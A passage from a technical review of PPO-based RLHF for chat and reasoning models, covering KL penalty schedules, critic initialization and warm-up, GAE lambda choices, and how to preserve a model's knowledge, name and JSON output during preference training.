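One argument for such a schedule is that the critic makes its worst errors early, when a strong penalty can keep them from moving the policy too far from the starting model. Once the critic has improved, a weaker penalty lets the policy learn more freely. Fudan's results only partly support this argument, because early fluctuations appeared with every coefficient the group tried.

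The argument against it is that the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from familiar text, so the penalty is weakest when the policy most needs it. The invented training log from the discussion of collapse illustrates the problem. In that log, step 600 was the best checkpoint and step 1,000 was a collapsed model. Subtracting the penalty from the mean reward gives:

| Coefficient | Step 200 | Step 400 | Step 600 | Step 800 | Step 1,000 |
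|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.30 | −1.90 | −5.60 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −1.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 0.005 | 0.39 | 0.88 | 1.26 | 1.81 | 2.40 |

With a coefficient of 0.2, none of these checkpoints scores above the SFT model's 0. With 0.1, the best checkpoint, step 600, has the highest total. With 0.005, the collapsed model has the highest total by a wide margin. Any coefficient between about 0.055 and 0.13 would favour step 600, but the operator could not have worked out that range without the human ratings. A schedule that decays from 0.2 to 0.005 passes through that range before reaching a value that rewards collapse.

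The shape of the decay also matters, but Yang and colleagues do not specify it. With a linear decay over 350 iterations, the penalty coefficient would drop below 0.05 after about 270 iterations, leaving about 80 with a weak penalty. With an exponential decay, it would drop below 0.05 after about 130, leaving about 220.

Baichuan's chat models evidently did not collapse. The run may have ended before the weak penalty let the policy move too far, or the rewards may have been small enough for a coefficient of 0.005 to still restrain it. Baichuan published no ablation with a constant coefficient, so we can't tell whether the decay helped, had no effect or made collapse more likely.

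### Reasoning runs that drop the penalty

In 2025, several teams training models to reason removed the KL penalty. In *DAPO* (2025), researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University trained a 32B Qwen2.5 base model on mathematics problems using a revised version of GRPO. They argued that the penalty was unnecessary because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from the initial model, whereas RLHF tries to change a model's behaviour while keeping it close.

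Their model went from near 0% to 50% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 47% for DeepSeek's run from the same base model. A breakdown of the gains starts from a GRPO run at 30% and adds five changes one at a time, but removing the KL penalty is not one of them. The result shows that a run can succeed without the penalty, but not whether removing it helped.

DAPO kept the ratio clip but raised its upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28. With the usual limit, a token with a probability of 1% could rise only to 1.2% before its gradient vanished, and DAPO reports that the policy's entropy fell quickly and its responses became nearly identical. The wider limit let the token reach 1.28%. Accuracy rose from 36% to 38%, a gain of less than one problem on a 30-problem competition. The clip may have mattered more here than at Fudan because DAPO made 16 updates per batch instead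 of four, which gave the policy more steps in which to reach the limit.

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company StepFun and Tsinghua University, went further. It trained base models of up to 32B parameters using ordinary PPO with a critic, but no KL penalty or entropy bonus, and training was stable at every size. It also updated the policy only once per batch. A ratio clip can take effect only from the second update, so neither clipping nor a KL penalty limited how far the policy drifted.

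Hu and colleagues' recipe had other sources of stability. Each batch held 8,192 responses (64 to each of 128 prompts), compared with 128 at Fudan, and they normalised the advantages over the whole batch. Their result may not hold for a team that drops the KL penalty but keeps a small batch.

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey, summarises ablations that give better evidence on the penalty itself. In tests for Open-Reasoner-Zero, the penalty was not essential and could limit the growth in response length. The team behind Skywork-OR1, another reasoning model, found that the penalty quickly pulled the KL towards zero, after which accuracy on AIME stopped improving. The Fudan team, by contrast, had seen better chat responses with a KL near zero. This may be because a chat model only has to change the style of its responses, while a reasoning model has to learn to write something quite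 different.

The survey also lists reasoning projects that kept the penalty and still improved substantially. One is *Logic-RL* (2025), which adopts GRPO's way of estimating it. The usual estimate for a sampled token is the log-ratio, which can be negative. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the policy gives it 0.2, the log-ratio is −0.69, and the "penalty" becomes a small bonus. GRPO uses

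$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

which is 2 − 0.69 − 1 = 0.31 for the same token and is never negative. Both estimates have the same average over many samples, but GRPO's never pays the policy for a token.

DAPO's objective, which has no KL penalty, has since become a common starting point for research on reasoning. *UloRL* (2025), on very long outputs, also removes the penalty. *FIPO* and *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) both use DAPO as their baseline. Some of this research still uses PPO with a KL penalty. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) includes the penalty in its PPO baseline, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. These rewards give the penalty's coefficient a fixed meaning, since a deduction of 0.15 is always 15% of the reward for a correct answer.

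### Why a checkable reward changes the case

The KL penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model because a reward model becomes unreliable on unfamiliar text. A program that compares a final answer with the correct one works just as well on unfamiliar text, so when it supplies the reward, there is less risk in letting the policy move further from the starting model.

*(N,K)-Puzzle* (2024) tests this difference on a small scale, with the task of combining N integers to produce a target number K. The researchers ran PPO without a KL penalty, using either the true reward or a learned reward model. Performance kept improving with the true reward, but with the reward model it improved for 2,500 steps and then fell below the baseline as the policy wrote responses unlike any in the reward model's training data.

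Adding a KL penalty did not fix the run that used the reward model. A strong penalty limited learning, and a weak one let performance fall. The researchers instead restricted the policy to tokens with high probability under the reference model. This was a toy task, and Fudan did find a KL coefficient that worked for dialogue, so the puzzle results are stronger evidence of a difference between the two rewards than against KL penalties in general.

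Staying near the starting model also matters more for chat runs than it did for DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero. A chat run starts from an SFT model that already answers sensibly, so moving away from it can easily make the answers worse. Those two started from base models, and DAPO's base model could solve almost none of the test problems.

There is also a practical reason to drop the KL penalty. When PPO adds up the penalty over tokens, it discourages long reasoning even if every token is close to what the reference model would write. DAPO allowed responses of up to 20,480 tokens. At a mean log-ratio of 0.01 per token, a 10,000-token response has a KL of 100 nats, and Qwen's coefficient of 0.04 would deduct 4 points from the reward. In DAPO a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, so the deduction would be twice the difference between them. This effect may explain the slower growth in length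 in the Open-Reasoner-Zero ablation. GRPO avoids the problem by averaging the penalty over the response's tokens, as the formula in *BFS-PO* (2026) shows.

A checkable reward still covers only what the program checks. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that a policy without a KL penalty may drift into incoherent or irrelevant text. The DAPO team saw gibberish and repeated words in very long responses, which it addressed by giving every token equal weight in the loss and penalising excessive length.

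Both teams also tried to make the check hard to exploit. The DAPO researchers rewrote problems so that every answer was an integer, which a program can compare without error. Hu and colleagues left out multiple-choice questions and proofs because their program could not grade them reliably. Filtering open-ended chat requests this way would discard most of what users ask for.

Recent evidence on learned reward models suggests keeping some protection, and Lambert's textbook still treats the KL penalty as usual in PPO. Baichuan's schedule ended at a coefficient of 0.005, the same value at which PPO with unmodified rewards collapsed in experiments by Fu and colleagues. The reward scales may differ, so this does not prove that Baichuan's final value was unsafe. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, a policy did well despite a large KL, but it used a specially retrained reward model,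 which the four Chinese teams lacked.

A team training a chat model against an ordinary reward model therefore has good reason to keep the penalty. It should fix the reward scale before choosing a coefficient, and log the reward and the penalty separately. A fall in the combined score can mean either that responses are getting worse or that the penalty is growing as the policy moves further from the starting model, and these problems require opposite changes to the coefficient.

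## Starting and training the critic

The KL penalty limits how far the policy drifts, but the direction of each update depends on the critic. A team therefore has to decide which weights to start the critic from, how long to train it before updating the policy, and how fast it should learn after that.

### Why a reward model is not yet a critic

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), started the critic as a copy of the reward model, and many later teams did the same. Both are language models in which a small output layer, the head, returns a number instead of predicting the next token.

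The reward model and the critic have different training targets. Reward-model training uses only the score at the last token of a finished response. The critic has to predict, at every token, the average reward the current policy would get by completing the response from there. For example, a reward model would probably give half a recipe a low score because it is a poor response, but the critic should predict a high reward if the policy usually finishes recipes well.

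The correct value prediction also depends on which policy generates the text. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports that GPT-5, although a strong language model, estimated values poorly when it had too little information about the policy.

A critic copied from the reward model may also start on the wrong scale, because it has to predict rewards after any normalization. In the earlier four-score example, the writing responses averaged 3.5 before normalization and 0.98 after, so a copy would start about 2.5 too high. With Zhipu's reference reward, a copy would be off by the reference response's score, whereas a critic that predicted zero everywhere would be right on average at first. This may be why Zhipu's report mentions no critic warm-up.

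### Four tokens and a critic that starts too low

Suppose a four-token response earns a reward of 1 no matter how the policy completes it. The true value is then 1 at every token, so every advantage should be zero. But a critic copied from a reward model that gives unfinished text low scores might predict 0.2 before the first token, then 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 before the next three.

With $\gamma = 1$, all four TD errors are 0.2. The prediction rises by 0.2 after each of the first three tokens, and the final reward is 0.2 above the last prediction. With $\lambda = 0.9$, GAE adds them up from the end of the response:

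| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's prediction | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| TD error | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Advantage | 0.688 | 0.542 | 0.380 | 0.200 |
| Normalised advantage | 1.29 | 0.49 | −0.40 | −1.39 |

Without normalization, PPO would make all four tokens more likely, especially the first. Normalization subtracts the mean of 0.452 and divides by the standard deviation of 0.182. PPO would then make the first two tokens more likely and the last two less likely, although none of the four affected the reward.

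A better critic would not necessarily help here. If it predicted 0.92, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.98, the raw advantages would be a tenth as large, but the normalised ones would be the same. In a real minibatch, genuine differences between responses would account for more of the spread in advantages as the critic improved. But if the critic's predictions rise in the same way in every response, averaging over more responses doesn't remove the error.

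### Fudan's comparison of starting points

Zheng and colleagues recognised this mismatch and called the reward model an imperfect choice for initialising the critic. They compared two critics using PPO-max as the base, one initialised from the reward model and the other from the SFT model with a random head. Both runs converged to similar results, and the choice affected only numerical stability early in training. They concluded that the critic can learn what it needs during PPO from either starting point.

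Training the critic before the policy made more difference. When the group trained the critic alone until its prediction loss approached zero, early PPO training was steadier. They attributed this to better advantage estimates. PPO-max therefore starts the critic from the reward model and pre-trains it.

Zheng and colleagues recommend this pre-training instead of learning-rate warm-up, in which the rates rise gradually from a low value. A low rate protects the policy from a bad critic but also slows the critic's learning, whereas pre-training delays only the policy's training.

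Shanghai AI Laboratory's *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a similar comparison with a somewhat different result. For the first few iterations of PPO, the critic that started from the reward model had a higher loss than the one that started from the SFT model. After about 20 iterations, its loss was consistently lower and its policy earned higher rewards. The InternLM2 team suggests that the high early loss reflects the difference between reward modeling and the critic's task, and that the reward model's better grasp of how to assess responses helps later.

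The two results are similar. The InternLM2 team discarded the reward model's head, so its critic kept what the reward model had learned about text but not the scale of its scores. This could have made the transfer easier. Neither comparison includes human ratings, so the case for starting from a reward model is modest, and a team without a suitable reward model can reasonably use the SFT model.

### Starting the policy without SFT

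The policy's starting point mattered far more than the critic's. When Zheng and colleagues ran PPO on a model without supervised fine-tuning (SFT), its language ability deteriorated severely and it earned lower rewards than the SFT model. They concluded that SFT is indispensable.

Reinforcement learning does not always need to start from an SFT model. In 2025, DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero both succeeded from base models. Their rewards came from checking final answers, so the base model only had to reach a correct answer occasionally for training to have something to reinforce. A chat reward model instead learns from comparisons between reasonably competent replies, and its scores may mean little on a base model's rambling text. The 2025 base models were also much stronger than Fudan's 7B model. For PPO on open-ended chat, Fudan's failure without SFT is still a good reason to begin with it.

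### How long to train the critic alone

The teams that report a warm-up chose quite different lengths, and their learning rates differ as well:

| Team | Critic trained alone | Policy learning rate | Critic learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan | until its loss neared zero | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Baichuan | 20 steps | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Qwen | 50 steps | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Zhipu | none reported | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
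| InternLM2 | 50 iterations | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |

Alibaba's team says its 50 steps let the critic adapt to different reward models. A company that keeps collecting comparisons will retrain its reward model often, and each new version may score on a different scale. Baichuan used the same learning rate as Alibaba for its 20 steps, but the batch sizes may have differed, so we can't say that Baichuan's critic learned less.

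Unlike a fixed number of steps, Fudan's rule adapts to the run, but a loss near zero is an odd target. Before the first token, even a perfect critic can only predict the average score of the responses the policy might write. In the four-score example, the variance of raw scores around their prompt's average was 0.25, so the squared error at the start of a response could not fall below 0.25 on average. A lower loss would suggest that the critic had memorised particular responses. The loss also depends on the reward scale. If a team clips rewards at ±0.3 and the KL penalty is still near zero, a critic that always predicts 0 has a loss of at most 0.09.

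Explained variance is easier to interpret:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{R}_t - V(s_t))}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{R}_t)}$$

Explained variance is 0 for a critic that gives the same prediction everywhere, whatever the scale of the rewards. It reaches 1 only if the critic predicts every return exactly, so even the best possible critic stays below 1 when responses to the same prompt earn different rewards. At the start of a response in the four-score example, the best possible value is 1 − 0.25/6.5, or about 0.96. Explained variance doesn't change if every prediction is lowered by the same amount, such as 0.5, so the average error is worth logging too.

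### Learning rates and value-loss clipping

After the warm-up, the critic has to track a policy that changes at every update, which is the usual argument for giving it a higher learning rate. Fudan set the critic's rate at about 3.3 times the policy's, and Alibaba and InternLM2 set it at five times. Baichuan and Zhipu used equal rates and still completed their runs, so a higher rate isn't essential. No team published a comparison of different ratios.

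Some teams also limit how far the critic's predictions can move in one round of updates. In the usual form of value-loss clipping, the loss for a token is

$$\max\Big\{(V - \hat{R})^2,\ \big(\mathrm{clip}(V,\,V_{\text{old}} - \epsilon_v,\,V_{\text{old}} + \epsilon_v) - \hat{R}\big)^2\Big\}$$

where $V_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction before the updates began. Once $V$ has moved towards the target by more than $\epsilon_v$, the clipped term is larger and its gradient is zero, so that token stops pulling on the critic.

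Alibaba set this limit to 0.15. In the four-token example, the first prediction would need about six rounds to rise from 0.2 to 1. If the target were 5 and the prediction started at 0, it would need about 34 rounds, which would use up much of a 50-step warm-up. A limit that steadies a well-trained critic can therefore slow a badly scaled one, so it makes sense to set the reward scale before choosing the limit.

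There is little evidence that clipping the value loss helps. Fudan included it in PPO-max, although it had conflicted with operations on the advantages when the group combined them. The InternLM2 team used neither value-loss clipping nor advantage normalization and found training remarkably stable, which it credits partly to repeatedly updating its reward model.

### Fudan's choice of lambda

Zheng and colleagues tried $\lambda$ at 0, 0.9 and 1. The advantages varied less at 0 and more at 1, but training at 0 was numerically less stable. They used 0.9 elsewhere because most earlier PPO implementations did, so the experiment doesn't show that 0.9 produces better answers than, say, 0.95 or 0.99.

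The InternLM2 team reports that a larger $\lambda$ brought higher rewards, and it settled on 0.99. At that value, a temporal-difference error 100 tokens later has a weight of 0.37 in the advantage estimate, compared with 0.00003 when $\lambda$ is 0.9.

### ByteDance's diagnosis of collapse in long reasoning

ByteDance researchers Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) argued in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that the critic's starting point could ruin a training run. They trained a 32B Qwen2.5 model to solve competition mathematics with a long chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning a model writes before its answer. A program gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. With ordinary PPO, responses became much shorter soon after training began, and accuracy fell too.

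Nothing in the program favoured short responses, so the team looked at the critic, which had started from a reward model. The critic predicted lower values for earlier tokens, as in the four-token example. This made the TD errors too high along the whole response, and they added up towards its beginning. The team concludes that this biased the policy towards early tokens and so shortened its responses.

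Extending the example shows one way this could happen. Suppose a second response ends after two tokens and also earns 1. The critic predicts 0.4 before the second token in both cases. The correct advantage is zero whether the policy stops there or continues, but GAE gives:

| $\lambda$ | Stop at token 2 | Continue to token 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.542 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

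Stopping looks better for any $\lambda$ below 1. With $\lambda = 1$, both choices get the same advantage even though the critic is still wrong, because GAE no longer uses the critic's later predictions.

In the first of two changes, Yuan and colleagues kept the policy fixed and trained the critic on the full final reward of the policy's responses, so that the critic matched the policy before PPO began. They write that this training should continue until both the loss and the explained variance are low enough, which must be a slip, since a good critic has a high explained variance. After this value pre-training, the collapse in response length disappeared.

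The team also set $\lambda$ to 1 for the critic's training targets, and kept it below 1 for the policy's advantages to reduce noise. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the final reward counts for less in the critic's targets earlier in the response, and the critic learns partly from its own later predictions. At $\lambda = 1$, the target is the reward that followed. They argue that noisy targets interfere less with learning to predict an average than with updating a policy.

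With responses limited to 8,000 tokens, ordinary PPO solved 5.6% of AIME problems, and PPO with both changes solved 41.9%. The policy's $\lambda$ mattered too:

| Policy's $\lambda$ | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34.3% |
| 0.95 | 41.3% |
| 0.99 | 41.9% |
| 1 | 29.4% |

The paper also reports 29.4% for a run without separate lambdas. That run matches the last row on three of the four reported figures, so it probably used $\lambda = 1$ for both models. If so, it shows that a lower $\lambda$ helps the policy but doesn't test whether a lower $\lambda$ hurts the critic.

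With a limit of 16,000 tokens, the revised PPO scored 48.8% on AIME, compared with 38.9% for GRPO. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, GRPO was slightly ahead. Most of the training data was mathematical, so the large gain on AIME may not carry over to other tasks.

Longer pre-training of the critic helped up to 100 steps. After the same 100 steps of PPO, AIME accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of pre-training, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the critic with 150 steps overfitted, but its other scores were about the same as with 100, so the drop may be noise. They also noticed that the critic's loss fell quickly at first and then slowly, which they interpret as the critic learning first the range of the rewards and then which tokens are promising. Very short pre-training might therefore teach the critic the range but leave it poor at comparing tokens.

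### VAPO's ablations

The 2025 paper lists no result for a run without pre-training but with separate lambdas. The same ByteDance group filled that gap a month later. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, added five more changes and then removed each of the seven in turn. They again used a 32B Qwen2.5 model, this time without any SFT data, and gave the critic a 50-step warm-up. The accuracies below are averages over 32 attempts at the 2024 AIME:

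| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5% |
| VAPO without value pre-training | 11% |
| VAPO without separate lambdas | 33% |
| VAPO without length-adaptive $\lambda$ | 45% |
| Full VAPO | 60% |

Removing the critic's pre-training lowered the score the most, to 11%, and brought back the collapse. Ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain the drop, since three runs of the full method peaked at 60% to 61%. This is the best evidence so far that a critic needs its own training before PPO begins, at least for long reasoning.

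The length-adaptive rule addresses the fading signal. At $\lambda = 0.95$, an error 100 tokens later has a weight of only about 0.006. VAPO instead sets the policy's value from the length $l$ of each response:

$$\lambda_{\text{policy}} = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}, \qquad \alpha = 0.05$$

This gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. The window of later errors that strongly affect a token is then roughly 5% of the response's length, so it grows with the response. An error at the end still has almost no direct effect on the first token, with a weight of about two billionths at either length. The policy therefore still depends heavily on the critic, which is consistent with the damage from removing pre-training.

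*Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025), a theoretical critique, lists the critic's accuracy and the adaptive rule among the method's possible limitations and calls for rules with a firmer theoretical basis.

### Critics in 2026

Many reasoning systems train without a critic, but research on critics has continued, and recent recipes include warm-up as a normal step. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), the critic starts from the SFT model with a new head and trains alone for 30 steps. When a program checks the answers, a team may have no reward model to copy, so Fudan's finding that the critic can start from the SFT model is useful again.

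*T1* (2026), a paper on training agents that work in a computer terminal, describes a longer warm-up. Its researchers trained a policy and a critic together for a full pass through a dataset, kept only the critic, and then began the real run. They set $\lambda$ to 1 and the value clip to 0.2. They plot explained variance with and without the warm-up, but the two runs also used different datasets, so the plot can't isolate the warm-up's effect.

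*Bringing Value Models Back* describes a critic that writes out its reasoning before giving a value. The critic was first fine-tuned on synthetic reasoning traces and then trained with reinforcement learning to match the returns that the policy earned.

*S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem with training a new critic only on responses from the starting policy. Few of those responses are both long and correct, so the critic gets little practice at predicting success late in a long response. The Shanghai AI Laboratory team instead pre-trained its critic on responses from several policies of different strengths. In the team's tests, this improved the critic's early predictions and helped the policy learn.

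The new head causes another problem. If the head has weights $w$ and computes a prediction from the internal state $h$, an error $e$ gives the head a gradient of $eh$ and passes a gradient of $ew$ back to the rest of the model. With small initial weights, the head's gradient is much larger. Gradient clipping shrinks both by the same factor, so a large gradient in the head can almost stop the rest of the critic from learning.

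If the head's gradient has a length of 50 and the gradient for the rest of the critic has a length of 0.5, clipping the whole gradient to a length of 1 reduces the smaller part to 0.01. Clipping it to 10 reduces that part to 0.1. Shen, Cheng and colleagues raised the critic's clipping threshold from 1 to 10 for this reason. Baichuan used a threshold of 0.5 for all its models. If its critic also had a new head, much of the 20-step warm-up may have gone into training that head.

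The S3AC recipe gives the critic a learning rate five times the policy's, as Alibaba did in 2023, and two passes over each batch instead of one. It also uses VAPO's length rule, but with $\alpha = 1.5$, so an error at the last token carries a weight of about 0.51 at the first. The policy therefore depends much less on the critic's later predictions than it does in VAPO. The full method outperformed a modern GRPO variant on average at every size tested, up to 397B parameters.

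### Whether long responses explain the difference

Fudan found that the critic's initialization hardly mattered, while ByteDance found that initializing the critic from a reward model could ruin training. Response length probably explains the different results, because the reward has to propagate back through more tokens in a longer response. Chat responses run to hundreds of tokens, and the ByteDance runs allowed thousands.

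But fading rewards can't be the full explanation, because they had already faded in Fudan's runs, where $\lambda = 0.9$ gave an error 100 tokens later even less weight than ByteDance's 0.95 does. The false preference for stopping also depends little on length. For example, if the critic's predictions rise evenly from 0 to 1 over a response, and stopping halfway earns the same reward of 1 as finishing, then stopping has an advantage of 0.5 at $\lambda = 0.95$. Continuing has an advantage of about 0.07 in a 300-token response and 0.003 in an 8,000-token response, so the policy would strongly favour stopping in both.

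Response length could matter more through its effect on the critic's training. With a critic $\lambda$ of 0.95, each update carries the final reward back about 20 tokens before its weight falls to roughly a third. At that rate, it would take about 15 updates to cover 300 tokens and 400 to cover 8,000. Real critics need fewer because they generalise between responses, but they still learn sooner when responses are short. Fudan may have avoided this problem because its paper defines the critic's target as the full return, which is equivalent to a critic $\lambda$ of 1.

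Several other differences would also have protected Fudan's policy. Fudan used a KL penalty in its comparison, while Yuan and colleagues set theirs to zero, and Fudan's policy learned half as fast. Fudan's reward model favoured long responses, which would have worked against pressure to shorten them. Shortening also does less harm in chat, because a reply can lose a few sentences and remain useful, while a reasoning model that stops checking its work may lose the ability training was meant to improve.

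Longer responses therefore probably made the damage worse, but these studies can't show by how much, because the task, the reward and the penalty also changed. A direct test would vary only the length limit, with and without critic pre-training. Until someone runs that test, chat teams have little reason to skip this pre-training, which added only 20 steps at Baichuan and 50 at Alibaba to runs that typically last several hundred.

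## Preserving knowledge, identity and output formats during PPO

A good critic helps PPO optimize the reward accurately, but the reward covers only part of what a chat model can do. Preference training can make a model lose knowledge or skills, which researchers call the alignment tax. Hou and colleagues at Zhipu describe "capability forgetting" in their own model. After SFT, the model called itself ChatGLM, but after PPO it told users who asked that it was "an AI assistant". It also began to produce invalid JSON. JSON is a structured text format that other programs read, and an application that extracts information from documents may need it. The application can't use a response it can't parse, even if the response looks sensible to a person.

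Hou and colleagues suggest two causes: the SFT and PPO data covered different situations, and the reward model could not evaluate such fine details.

### Why the curves stay steady

"An AI assistant" is a true and polite answer when a user asks a chat model what it is. Annotators who judge helpfulness and safety have little reason to mark it down, so the reward model may never learn to favor answers that give the product's name. The reward can then keep rising during PPO even as the model stops giving that name.

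The KL penalty offers limited protection because the training loop measures KL only on the prompts used for PPO. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 asks for the model's name, and the probability of "ChatGLM" falls from 98% to 2%, with the rest going to "an AI assistant". The KL on that prompt is about 3.7 nats, but it adds only 0.004 to the average over all prompts. If no prompt asks for the name, it adds nothing, but the model's answer to that question can still change because the same weights produce every response and a habit learned on other prompts can carry over.

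JSON can break with even less drift. Suppose a response has 100 tokens of brackets, quotation marks and commas, all of which must be right. If the model gets each one right with a probability of 99.99%, about 1% of its responses are invalid. If that probability falls to 99.9%, about 10% are invalid. The KL for this change is only 0.14 nats per response, whereas the best checkpoint in the invented training log had drifted by 8 nats. With Fudan's coefficient of 0.05, the KL penalty for the change would reduce the reward by only 0.007.

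### Two losses that bring back old data

Fudan and Alibaba both adopted a remedy from OpenAI's InstructGPT, which is to keep training the policy on ordinary pre-training text during PPO. Zheng and colleagues write the combined objective, which training maximises, as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppo-ptx}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{clip}}(\theta) + \lambda_{\text{ptx}}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

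Here $x$ is a passage of text, not a prompt, and $\lambda_{\text{ptx}}$ is a weight unrelated to the $\lambda$ in GAE. Zhipu instead added a loss on a small set $\mathcal{D}_S$ of human-written prompts and responses for particular tasks. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_r(\theta) - \beta \sum_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{D}_S} \log \pi_\theta(y|x)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_r$ is the loss from the reward. Hou and colleagues write $\beta$ for both this weight and the KL coefficient, and don't give a value for either.

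Apart from the sign convention, the two added terms work the same way, raising the probability of fixed text one token at a time. The size of the gradient on a token's score before the softmax (the step that turns scores into probabilities) is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. This factor is 0.02 while the policy still gives "ChatGLM" a probability of 98%, and it grows to 0.9 if the probability falls to 10%. The loss therefore has little effect until an ability starts to fade.

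The data differs. Pre-training text covers many subjects, so it can protect factual knowledge, grammar and, if the mix includes them, code and mathematics, but not a name that the model learned only during SFT. It also contains plenty of JSON but few examples of a user asking for certain fields and getting only those fields back.

Human-written pairs can protect that behaviour, and a few hundred may be enough to preserve the model's name. But they protect only the tasks the team included, and the team usually learns from its users which ones it left out. A small set also repeats often during a run, so the policy may memorise the pairs without keeping the general skill. The two kinds of data complement each other, though none of the four teams reports using both.

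### What the teams observed

Of the four teams, only Fudan published a comparison of PPO with and without a pre-training loss. Zheng and colleagues tested their Chinese models on C-Eval, a set of about 13,000 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects and at four levels of difficulty. The model scored lower after PPO-max than after SFT, and adding the pre-training loss reduced the decline. They show the scores in a bar chart and give no values in the text. With that many questions, a score near 50% has a sampling error of about 0.4 percentage points, so the choice of questions would be unlikely to explain even a two-point fall. But with only one run of each kind, the difference could still be ordinary variation between runs.

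Zheng and colleagues list the pre-training loss as part of the PPO-max recipe, but the chart shows PPO-max and PPO with the pre-training loss (PPO-ptx) as separate models. The PPO-max model in the chart presumably lacked the loss. The paper also doesn't give the weight $\lambda_{\text{ptx}}$ or report whether people liked the PPO-ptx model's answers as much as those from a model trained without the loss.

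Alibaba's team described what worked for Qwen but gave no figures. With its reward model, the KL penalty was enough to prevent the alignment tax on benchmarks outside code and mathematics, such as those for common-sense knowledge and reading comprehension. The pre-training loss worked only with far more pre-training data than PPO data. Giving that loss too much weight kept the policy from aligning with the reward model, while giving it too little barely reduced the tax.

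The exception for code and mathematics makes sense, because one wrong token can ruin a program or a calculation, just as it can ruin JSON. It is also plausible that so much text is needed. If one document in 10,000 covers a subject, a sample of 28,000 documents (the number of prompts Fudan had) would contain about three on it, and a sample ten times as large would contain about 28.

Alibaba's first remark is harder to reconcile with Fudan's result, since PPO-max included a KL penalty and C-Eval scores still fell. The two teams used similar coefficients but may have had different reward scales. C-Eval also covers academic and professional subjects, and knowledge of these may be easier to lose than common sense. A team should test whether the KL penalty alone protects knowledge before relying on it.

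Zhipu describes the problem and judges that its added loss helped, but it reports no run without that loss for comparison. On AlignBench, where GPT-4 scores answers to 683 Chinese questions out of 10, the 32B model's overall score rose after PPO, which hid a fall in its professional knowledge score from 7.47 to 7.27. The 6B model's score in the same category rose from 4.80 to 5.93, so the small fall at 32B may be noise.

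### Testing before and after PPO

A team can look for these losses by running the same tests on the SFT model and on each PPO checkpoint it might release:

| Ability | Test | Passing response | Data more likely to protect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Questions about name and developer, in Chinese and English | Gives the correct name | Task pairs |
| JSON | Extraction tasks with specified fields | A program can parse it and finds the right fields | Task pairs |
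| Chinese and English knowledge | C-Eval and MMLU, an English test of general knowledge | Chooses the correct option | Pre-training text |
| Code | Short programming problems | Passes the problem's tests | Pre-training text with code |
| Mathematics | Problems with one final answer | Gives the correct answer | Pre-training text with mathematics |

The identity and JSON test prompts should not appear in the supervised data, or the model could pass by memorising the answers. The prompts should also vary, since a model may give its name correctly when asked directly but get it wrong ten turns into a conversation. JSON outputs should be checked by parsing them rather than by next-token loss, because a drop in per-token accuracy from 99.99% to 99.9% hardly changes the loss but can make many more long outputs invalid.

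Fifty prompts are too few for the JSON test, because a fall in validity from 99% to 96% would be a change of only one or two responses. With 500 prompts per checkpoint, the standard error of the difference is about one point, so a three-point fall would be fairly convincing.

A score can also drop because the model's output format changed. In *Replay for LLM Continual Learning with Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026), models seemed to forget how to solve problems from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, but the score mostly measured whether the response included a line in the one format the benchmark's parser could read. Regrading the answers with a more lenient parser would distinguish lost reasoning ability from changed formatting. Both problems matter to a product, but a few formatting examples might fix only the second.

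Testing the base model is also worthwhile, at least on knowledge, code and mathematics, because SFT may already have done damage that a comparison between SFT and PPO would miss. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) argues for measuring forgetting over the whole sequence of post-training stages.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

Two studies from 2025 found that reinforcement learning preserves old abilities much better than supervised fine-tuning. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained instruction-following models of up to 8B parameters on one task and tested them on others, including mathematics and safety. They used correct responses from a 70B Llama model for supervised training, and GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one for reinforcement learning. The table shows the gain on the trained task and the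 average drop on the others, in percentage points. A negative drop is a small improvement.

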